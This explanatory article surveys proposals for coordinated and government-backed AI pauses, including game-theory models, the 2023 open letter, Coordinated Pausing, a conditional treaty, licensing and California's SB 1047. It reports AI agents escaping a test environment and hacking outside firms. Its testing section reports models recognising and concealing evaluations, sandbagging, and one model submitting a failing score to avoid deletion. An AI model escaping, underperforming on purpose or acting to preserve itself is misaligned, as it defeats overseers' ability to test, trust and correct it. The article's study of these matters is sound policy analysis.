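# Coordinated and government-backed pauses in independent AI safety plans

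## Why companies and countries want others to stop too

A pause in artificial intelligence (AI) development is coordinated when several developers or countries halt together on shared terms, and government-backed when a state orders or enforces it. Proposals for both have multiplied since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Many of these proposals are independent plans, written by people outside the companies that build the most capable AI. Nearly all of them start from the same problem: a developer that stops alone falls behind those that continue, and the danger that made it stop may still come from another developer.

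The plans concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main fear behind the plans is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many plans define their limits by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) links the rise in capability to ever larger training runs and recommends compute for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. For scale, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model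 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A known weakness of compute as a measure is therefore that the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

AI systems have also begun to do the research that produces the next AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, calls the end point of this trend recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. No one has reached that point. But by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If progress compounds in this way, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal and would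 be harder to give up.

### Four kinds of halt

In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops regardless of what the others do. OpenAI did something like this in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic grants that a company can begin a lone pause at once, but expects that it would mainly change who leads. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) urges individual countries, especially the United States, to impose a pause immediately, but does not expect any of them to keep it up for long while rivals continue training.

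A conditional pledge is a promise to stop that binds only if named others also stop. Anthropic came close to making one in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. However, it stated an expectation rather than a promise, and it didn't name the other developers.

States can also agree among themselves to halt AI development. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training and research.

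Finally, a government can require a halt by law, even if companies don't want one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. That halt cut off access to finished models, which is a smaller step than stopping the training of new ones.

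A law reaches only the developers under its jurisdiction. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) therefore argues that a national government could peacefully stop a race between companies, but that stopping a race between countries would take unprecedented international coordination. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Under a US–Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement, it estimated that the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These rough figures from November 2025 measure the time rivals would need to reach the American frontier of that date, and the draft says it is unclear how far that frontier was from superintelligence.

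### Two companies, two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can be used to examine whether a rival's halt would make stopping worthwhile. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, presents a simple model of two countries racing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The winner gets a large prize and the other a smaller one. If both pick the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. Acceleration by either country imposes a penalty on both, representing the risk of catastrophe.

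The same arithmetic applies to two companies if "stop" means pausing for safety work and resuming later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and that a company that stops while its rival races has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. If both stop, each can expect 6, halfway between the prizes. If only one stops, it can expect 4 and its rival 8, each minus the shared cost. If both race, each can expect 6 minus that cost. The table compares the payoffs under a small shared cost and a larger one, with company 1's payoff first in each pair.

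| Company 1 | Company 2 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 1 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Races | Stops | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Stops | Races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Races | Races | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When the cost is small, company 1 does better by racing whatever company 2 does. It gets 7 rather than 6 if company 2 stops, and 5 rather than 3 if company 2 races. Company 2 faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both stopped.

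With the larger cost, company 1 still prefers to race if company 2 races (3 rather than 1), but it now prefers to stop if company 2 stops (6 rather than 5). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a deer only together and who will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. It has two stable outcomes, one where both companies stop and one where both race, and both companies prefer the first. Even with the same prizes, the game becomes a stag hunt when the shared cost exceeds 2, the average amount a company would gain, before that cost, by racing against a rival that had stopped.

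### When a promise is enough

In the prisoner's dilemma, even a sincere promise by company 2 to stop achieves nothing, because company 1 gains a point by racing against a company that keeps its word. Company 2 can see this, so it has no reason to keep the promise. Somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty for racing of a little more than 1 point would wipe out the gain from cheating a rival that has stopped, and so turn the game into a stag hunt. A penalty of more than 2 would make stopping the better choice even against a company that races. These are expected penalties, so if inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fine must be twice as large. Imposing such penalties takes an authority that can find out what the companies are doing and fine them.

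In the stag hunt, each side races only because it fears the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who call this game a "trust dilemma" in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a credible promise to stop if the other side stops is then enough to get the other side to stop. Verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, also works without changing the payoffs, because cheating is pointless if the other side would see it and start racing too.

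The checks do not have to be perfect either. In the table's second game, company 1 should stop if it thinks the chance that company 2 will stop is above two-thirds. The required confidence falls as the gap between the good outcome and the bad one grows. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their game with payoffs of 10 each if both sides hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read row first, has these last two payoffs swapped, but their argument requires the order used here.) With those numbers, a side should stop if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They caution that when a state believes its survival is at stake, no realistic commitment can change what it stands to gain or lose.

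### Which game describes AI

Much of the disagreement over pauses is about whether racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Only if it is are the companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios called their position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" when it reported on a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,200 of their employees asked the US government to help build the means for a slowdown. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the label.

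Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion by starting from a claim made by advocates of racing, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it, and whoever did control it would hold overwhelming power at home. On these assumptions, the shared harm is very large and the game is a stag hunt. The argument applies less to a government that expects AI to bring an ordinary economic or military edge, because it sees a smaller prize and a smaller danger.

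Fear of catastrophe does not by itself make a country stop. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders think Chinese supremacy would be as bad as losing control, they will build superintelligence.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad losing control must look to a state before it stops racing. It measures that loss in multiples of the value of a safe win and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is achievable, the model predicts a race when the states put the loss below about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times,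 the game is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. If one state is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the laggard races to catch up. The leader's promises don't help in that case, because the laggard's decision to race doesn't depend on them.

The outcome therefore depends on what states believe about the loss. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but think it is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls, an international declaration and new government safety institutes. These show concern, but they are weaker evidence that any government considers the loss several times as large as the prize, because none of them required much sacrifice.

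Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish cheating later. *Why I think pause is impossible*, another LessWrong essay, objects that the first to reach superintelligence might end the game, leaving no later round in which to punish anyone. Abraham and colleagues model a version of this by giving AGI some chance of arriving in every round. Cooperation can survive if arrival in any one round is unlikely and both sides do better in the meantime from mutual restraint than from a mutual race. An agreement that would hold while AGI is some way off could still fail as it gets closer, because the threat of later punishment weakens and the choice reverts to the single round in the table.

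### Five questions for any plan

A plan for a halt must specify what triggers the halt, who enforces it, how others verify it, when it ends, and what must already be true for it to work. Anthropic similarly wrote in June 2026 that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

The trigger for a pause may be a failed safety test, a training run above some number of FLOP, a new law, or the news that rivals have stopped. The company itself, a national regulator or a group of states may enforce the pause. Enforcement is most important in plans that predict a prisoner's dilemma.

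Verification matters in either game, but it is difficult for AI. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman think verification would be manageable because a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary civilian AI, but they acknowledge that it would get harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use far less computing power.

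How long a halt lasts depends on its exit condition, which is what someone must show or agree to before it lifts. The 2023 letter proposed a six-month halt. PauseAI would allow training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed, and accepts that this may never happen.

PauseAI's proposal relies on inspectors being able to trace the chips used to train powerful models. They can do this because training takes many specialised chips, which come from a highly centralised supply chain. But the group expects training costs to fall until someone can build a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware, so it also considers limits on publishing new training methods and on making faster chips.

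## Pausing when a model fails a danger test (2023 to early 2025)

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) began the public argument over pauses. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but it set no test of danger. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers. If companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

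Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols was supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter has no provision for what happens if six months pass without such protocols. It also gives no measure of a model's power, although developers need to know before training whether a planned model falls under the ban. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the institute published nine days after the letter's date, refers to models "larger than GPT-4", but OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

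The letter collected 31,810 signatures. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when the letter first made the news (Fortune, 2023). No leading company joined the pause, and no government imposed one.

PauseAI adopted the GPT-4 threshold and called for a treaty, signed by every UN member state, that would halt the training of more powerful models. The October 2024 version of its proposal counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs and the release of new models. The halt has no end date because it would last until safety is guaranteed. PauseAI would also test models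 for dangerous capabilities before release, but it warns against relying on such tests alone.

### Stopping when one model fails

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all frontier developers stop some of their work whenever any one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model. It came out about a week after the letter's six months would have ended. The evidence would come from dangerous capabilities evaluations, which check whether a model can do things that might cause severe harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon. A model "fails" such an evaluation if it succeeds at the dangerous task.

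Suppose company A tests a half-trained model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer systems. Company A stops training the model and doesn't release it. It also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and holds back related research. It cannot restrict a model that has been available for anyone to download, so Alaga and Schuett want participating companies to keep their frontier models on servers they control.

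Company A then notifies its rivals directly, by public announcement, or through an auditor or industry body. Companies B and C stop developing and deploying models similar to A's. Similarity might depend on a model's design, size, training data or training compute, but Alaga and Schuett leave the question of how to measure it to later research. This is a large gap, because B will have a strong incentive to argue that its model is different.

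During the pause, A isolates the model, guards it against theft and tries to work out why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer and adds controls on who can use it and how. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the danger threshold and using harder, more varied tests, but they don't give a number for either threshold. They want pauses to be rare because pausing is so disruptive, but a danger threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through.

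Because the halt is shared, A has less reason to hide a failure. If only A had to stop, admitting the problem would let B take the lead, but if B has to stop as well, A loses time without falling far behind. The same rule also gives companies a reason to fake failures. A company that is behind could trigger a pause to catch up, and one that is ahead could do so to hold others back. Alaga and Schuett would counter this with transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably take several teams.

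### From public pressure to law

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can make a company stop.

| Version | Who runs the tests | How rivals find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
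| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, under a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | The regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing needs no contract or new law, so it is the easiest approach to start but also to ignore. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the alternatives. A contract adds penalties, but a company can pay the fine and keep training, so they suggest tying the fine to revenue to make a breach too expensive. They also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, to require its members to promise to pause.

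Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor was the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. Every developer would face the same tests and thresholds. The auditor could also tell developers when a rival's model failed, so they would not need an agreement with each other that might break antitrust law. But the auditor could stop work worth billions of dollars, and in 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one suitable organisation, ARC Evals (now METR). Testing is also risky, because some tests deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

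Eventually they want a law. Only a legal requirement gives an elected government a part in the decision, and it should produce the highest compliance. But a law would be slow to pass, companies could lobby to weaken it, and a regulator under political pressure might choose not to enforce it.

None of this binds developers abroad. Alaga and Schuett considered the worry about China overblown, partly because they expected pauses to be short and US export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China. They also thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. That last reason is weaker now, because the MIRI draft put the American lead at only around six months in 2025. A pause of a few weeks would still use up little of that lead, but one that lasted until researchers had solved a hard safety problem could use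 up all of it.

### What 51 experts agreed to

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey as evidence that experts take the idea seriously. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists to judge 50 statements about what leading AI labs should do. About half of the 51 who replied worked at such labs. Among all respondents, 98% agreed at least somewhat that labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

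The survey shows that the principle had wide support among people who worked on AI safety and governance. It is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general thought, because Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in the field and probably favoured those they already knew. They also suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. People who would stop at the first sign of hacking skill and people who would stop only for a model that threatened civilisation could both accept the phrase "sufficiently dangerous".

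Some of the less prominent survey results bear more directly on a coordinated pause. Lab staff agreed less strongly than other respondents with the statement on pausing, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), although with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant. Notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model had the lowest average of the 50 practices, at 0.4. That involves telling a rival about a coming product, and practices closer to warning it of a danger scored much higher. Reporting safety incidents averaged 1.7, and sharing security information across the industry averaged 1.5, with no respondent disagreeing with the latter.

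### Now or at the first failed test

In the debate that followed the letter, supporters of a conditional pause argued that waiting for a trigger was better than stopping at GPT-4. By the time the pause came, safety researchers would have more powerful models to study, and evidence of danger would be stronger, so governments might tolerate a longer halt. Companies would not have to stop anything they were already doing. Many people who opposed a ban on everything above GPT-4 could accept that nobody should build a system that looks very dangerous. One suggested trigger was a model that could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help.

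A fixed compute limit also protects less as algorithms improve. One estimate in that debate was that the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 after two years to give the same protection.

The simple ban is also easy to explain in a sentence, gives companies fewer ways to game it, and does not depend on noticing the danger in time. Supporters of the conditional ban answered the last point by proposing a trigger well short of the capability they feared. That assumes testers know roughly where the danger begins. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares waiting to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It,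 Everyone Dies*, rejects a later trigger on the grounds that the situation is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late.

The choice therefore depends on how good the tests are. Waiting leads to better research and wider support if the tests give early, clear warnings, but it has no benefit if the first clear warning is a catastrophe.

### The overhang objection

One objection to any pause on training is that chips and ideas accumulate during it, so progress jumps when it ends. Suppose the largest training run a company can afford triples every year. A company that doesn't pause would train models with 3, 9 and 27 times today's compute over three years, and could learn from each before building the next. A company that pauses for the first two years could go straight to 27 times today's compute in the third, skipping the two smaller models in which it might have found a problem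 while it was still manageable.

Better algorithms add to the jump. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers restricted to small models would improve their algorithms during the pause, then apply all the improvements at once when they regained their computing power. Regulators would then face a much larger advance than the small one they had prepared for.

One reply is that the company in this example reaches 27 in the third year with or without the pause, so the jump only returns it to where it would have been. The drawback is the lost experience with the models in between. The benefit is two years in which nobody has the more dangerous systems and safety researchers can work on the existing ones. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much those researchers can learn without newer models. The strongest reason for pausing late is therefore that the models available for study would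 already show the problem.

A pause can also slow the pile-up of technical advances. Alaga and Schuett want it to cover research that makes models more capable, as well as the release of models. However, this research overlaps with safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made models more useful. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power for safety work during a pause. PauseAI's possible limits on new training methods and faster chips would go further.

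Supporters of conditional pauses also expected progress to have slowed by the time their trigger came, which would make the jump in capability after a pause smaller. Little has happened since to support that expectation. If better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, a pause that froze only the size of training runs would not address the larger source of the overhang.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

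In a November 2024 article in Time, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed putting a conditional pause into international law. The countries that signed, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments had set up to test models, would decide when that point had come.

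*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) sets out the terms. The institutes would first choose a compute threshold above which a model needs oversight. The paper gives no number, and the thresholds in the plans it reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The institutes or other public bodies would examine models above the threshold at intervals during development, with at least some access to their inner workings. The developer might also have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

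If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the signatory governments would have to make sure that development of the model stopped. This halt is narrower than the one in Coordinated Pausing because it applies only to the rejected model, not to similar models elsewhere. The paper gives no separate condition for ending the halt, so presumably the developer may continue once it has convinced the institutes that the risk is acceptable.

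To catch anyone training in secret, governments would track sales of AI chips, use remote sensing to look for data centres, and carry out inspections. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use. Military projects would ideally fall under the same rules. Scholefield and colleagues make no exemption for a joint international laboratory, whereas several other plans would let one build models that are off limits to everyone else.

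The proposed treaty leaves the institutes to decide when to pause. In the comments on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, a reader objected that the plan called itself a solution but left the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. Otto, who had posted the proposal for the Observatory, acknowledged that others would have to fill in a lot, including "the crucial question of when to pause". The *Time* article counted China among the countries with an institute. Scholefield and colleagues found a few months later that China had no official national one, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

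### Where 0.002% a year comes from

The *Time* article suggests that developers could go on building more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of their model was below, say, 0.002% (1 in 50,000) a year, "the safety threshold we accept for nuclear reactors".

The main American benchmarks are different. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) gives two: severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation (0.01% a year), and a large release of radioactive material less than once in 1,000,000 years (0.0001% a year). Scholefield and colleagues cite the core damage figure when they recommend safety cases.

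The article names no source for 0.002%, but the number matches a 2008 Electric Power Research Institute estimate that core damage occurs at US reactors once in 50,000 reactor-years. If that is the source, the figure describes how safe engineers believed existing reactors were, not a limit anyone had set. Even the official benchmarks are not conditions for a licence. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that risk estimates were too uncertain for that, and told its staff to use the benchmarks to judge whether its regulations as a whole were adequate.

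The comparison is also too lenient. A reactor core can be damaged without harming anyone outside the plant, as at Three Mile Island in 1979. The benchmark for a large radioactive release is a hundred times stricter because the consequences are worse. The Observatory fears that losing control of AI could mean human extinction, and the same reasoning would call for a far lower limit than either benchmark. The 0.002% limit also applies to each model separately, so fifty models that all just met it could together carry a risk of about 0.1% a year, or 1% over a decade.

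No current method can measure a probability this small for an AI model. Nuclear engineers don't measure such small probabilities directly either, but estimate how often each part of a plant fails and combine those estimates to work out how likely an accident is. If a cooling pump breaks down once in 100 years and its backup fails to start one time in 100, the plant loses both about once in 10,000 years. This calculation is correct only if the two failures are independent. A single event can cause several failures at once, as in 2011, when a tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima.

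That year, the Natural Resources Defense Council counted 11 reactors with serious core damage in about 14,400 reactor-years worldwide, or one in roughly 1,300 reactor-years. That rate is nearly 40 times the American estimate. The two figures cover different reactors, and some of the 11 went back into service after repairs, but the size of the gap shows how much a calculated risk can differ from the observed rate.

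AI has no equivalent list of parts with known failure rates, and researchers disagree about how control might fail. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a yearly risk is below 1 in 50,000, evaluators would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure (three divided by the risk). Running 150,000 copies of one model for a year would not be enough, because copies share the same flaws. Similarly, if a model behaves well in 1,000 randomly chosen test scenarios, evaluators can conclude only that it probably misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of scenarios like them.

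A numerical target could still be useful, because a developer would have to set out which accidents it had considered and how likely it thought each one was, and an institute could challenge those assumptions. But the final figure would be the institute's judgement, and two institutes with the same evidence could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

### What the trigger needs

Both Coordinated Pausing and the treaty need tests that detect danger in time, honest reporting of the results, and a judge that competitors trust. Scholefield and colleagues accept that such tests do not fully exist. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues also quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

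Tests can also raise false alarms, because a model that answers difficult biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, therefore wants tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with access to the model get further than those without it. Such a trial would probably take longer than a standard test, and developers would keep training in the meantime.

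It is difficult to ensure that developers report test results honestly when failing is so expensive. Developers could train a model to pass tests they know about, so Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping some tests secret. A company could also have one version tested and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined differed from the one OpenAI released, though Alaga and Schuett do not suggest any intent to deceive. An auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the two versions, but developers often update a model after its release.

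Under the treaty, the institutes judging the models would belong to competing governments. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, and that institutes would have to accept each other's results. The US government would then have to trust a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa.

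Models that recognise tests have made early detection harder. *Evaluation Awareness* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, describes tests by the UK institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Its output mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who rely on what the model writes would miss most cases in which it recognises a test.

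A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the UK institute's findings by the law firm CMS, reports that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but that the institute had not yet seen one try to do so spontaneously. IAPS, however, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, without being told to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have noticed a test.

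This weakens the evidence from passed tests much more than the evidence from failed ones. A model that breaks into a secure system during an evaluation has the skill to do so, whatever it believed about the situation, but one that does not break in may either lack the skill or be holding back. Coordinated Pausing would therefore still respond to detected failures, but it could miss others. The treaty is more vulnerable because it lets development continue when the institutes are convinced that a model is safe, and much of their evidence would come from passed tests.

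## Licensing frontier AI and how companies' positions moved (2023 to 2025)

Under Coordinated Pausing and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers may continue until a test reveals a danger. Licensing reverses that default by forbidding an activity until a regulator is satisfied that the applicant can do it safely. The developer has to show that a model is safe enough, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. If no developer can show this, nobody may proceed, and the industry is paused without anyone having to declare a pause.

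A government could license the training of frontier models, their release, or large computing sites. A company that needed a training licence, for example to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one, would send the regulator a risk assessment and evidence that the model could not be stolen, then wait for a decision. A release licence would let the company train the model freely but not offer it to the public until the regulator had reviewed the tests. A licence for large computing sites would apply to the data centre's owner, who might have to identify big customers and refuse any training run that lacked a permit. The campaign group ControlAI later combined all three in A Narrow Path.

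Disclosure rules require a developer to publish its safety plans or report its test results, but they do not stop it from releasing a model, even if the results are alarming. Disclosure can still help bring about a halt, because regulators and courts cannot act on dangers they do not know about.

| Rule | What the law forbids without permission | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training licence | Starting a training run above a threshold | Runs below the threshold, and improvements made after training |
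| Release licence | Offering a finished model to the public | Theft, leaks and use of the model inside the company |
| Computing-site licence | Operating a data centre above a certain size | Training spread across many small sites |
| Disclosure rule | Nothing | Any danger that the developer reports and then accepts |

### The early case for licences

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early scholarly case for regulation. The 24 listed contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although being listed did not mean that a person or their employer endorsed every claim. The paper argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model, and that models spread quickly through theft, leaks and open release. A fine imposed after a model causes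 harm may therefore come too late.

They compared a release licence to drug approval, where a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. For AI, the outcome would depend on the risk the tests revealed. A model that could help design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be released with identity checks on users and limits on what they could do with it. If a model could design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-19-scale pandemic and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

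A release licence might not be enough, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. This argument is stronger now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's research, which a release licence would not cover.

Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that training might need a licence too, citing precedents from other fields. Builders of experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before testing them. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and submit to inspections. An AI developer might similarly have to secure its models against theft and assess the risks before each new training run.

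They thought that requiring licences for the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, once there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. Until then, they wanted governments to invest in standards and tests and to obtain more information from developers.

### What existing law allowed

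The federal government already had some relevant powers. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives the public about its safety testing, and people harmed by a product can sue for negligence. These powers can produce information or penalties, but they don't require companies to get permission.

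Export-control law comes closer to a licence, because the Commerce Department can require one before a company sends listed technology abroad. In its last days, the Biden administration extended this requirement to the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models. At a hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, welcomed Trump's plan to rescind the rule (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). The department kept its underlying power to require export licences, which was behind Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026. But that power concerns foreign access, so it is poorly suited to stopping a company from training a model in the United States for its own use.

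At an earlier hearing, in May 2023, senators had argued over whether regulators' existing powers were enough. Christina Montgomery of IBM said regulators could already act within their own fields, and she wanted rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons replied that those agencies were short of money and lacked many of the powers they would need.

### Altman asks for a licence

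OpenAI's Sam Altman went much further than Montgomery at that hearing. When asked what rules he would write, he proposed an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent auditors would check the results. In his opening statement, he mentioned licensing for both development and release.

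Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to base the threshold on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Small companies, open-source projects and individual researchers would be exempt.

When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him, he also said that the licensing scheme was meant for the approach of AGI, not for what models could do at the time. His proposal would therefore have imposed little on OpenAI's existing products. Congress was not close to passing a licensing bill, so he could also endorse the principle without accepting a particular regulator, deadline or penalty.

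### The fight over SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener put such principles into a California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). Its March version required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before they started training. A coalition led by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed this requirement. It resembled a training licence, except that developers made the determination themselves and could start training without state approval. The state could challenge the determination later.

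By July, the bill required developers to write safety and security protocols with tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. The state could sue a company whose protocol fell short, even if nobody had been hurt. In a letter that month, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill in that form. It argued that the science was too new for officials to prescribe good practice, and said that even its own safety policy had proved ambiguous when first applied to a product.

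Anthropic wanted developers to have to publish safety protocols but to decide what went in them. If a catastrophe followed, a court could have considered the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company was liable. Before any harm, the state could have acted only against a company that failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the bill's planned new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. These changes would have replaced most of the bill's power to stop a developer with liability after the harm. If the harm were as large as advocates of a pause fear, nobody might be left to sue, and liability could not be enforced.

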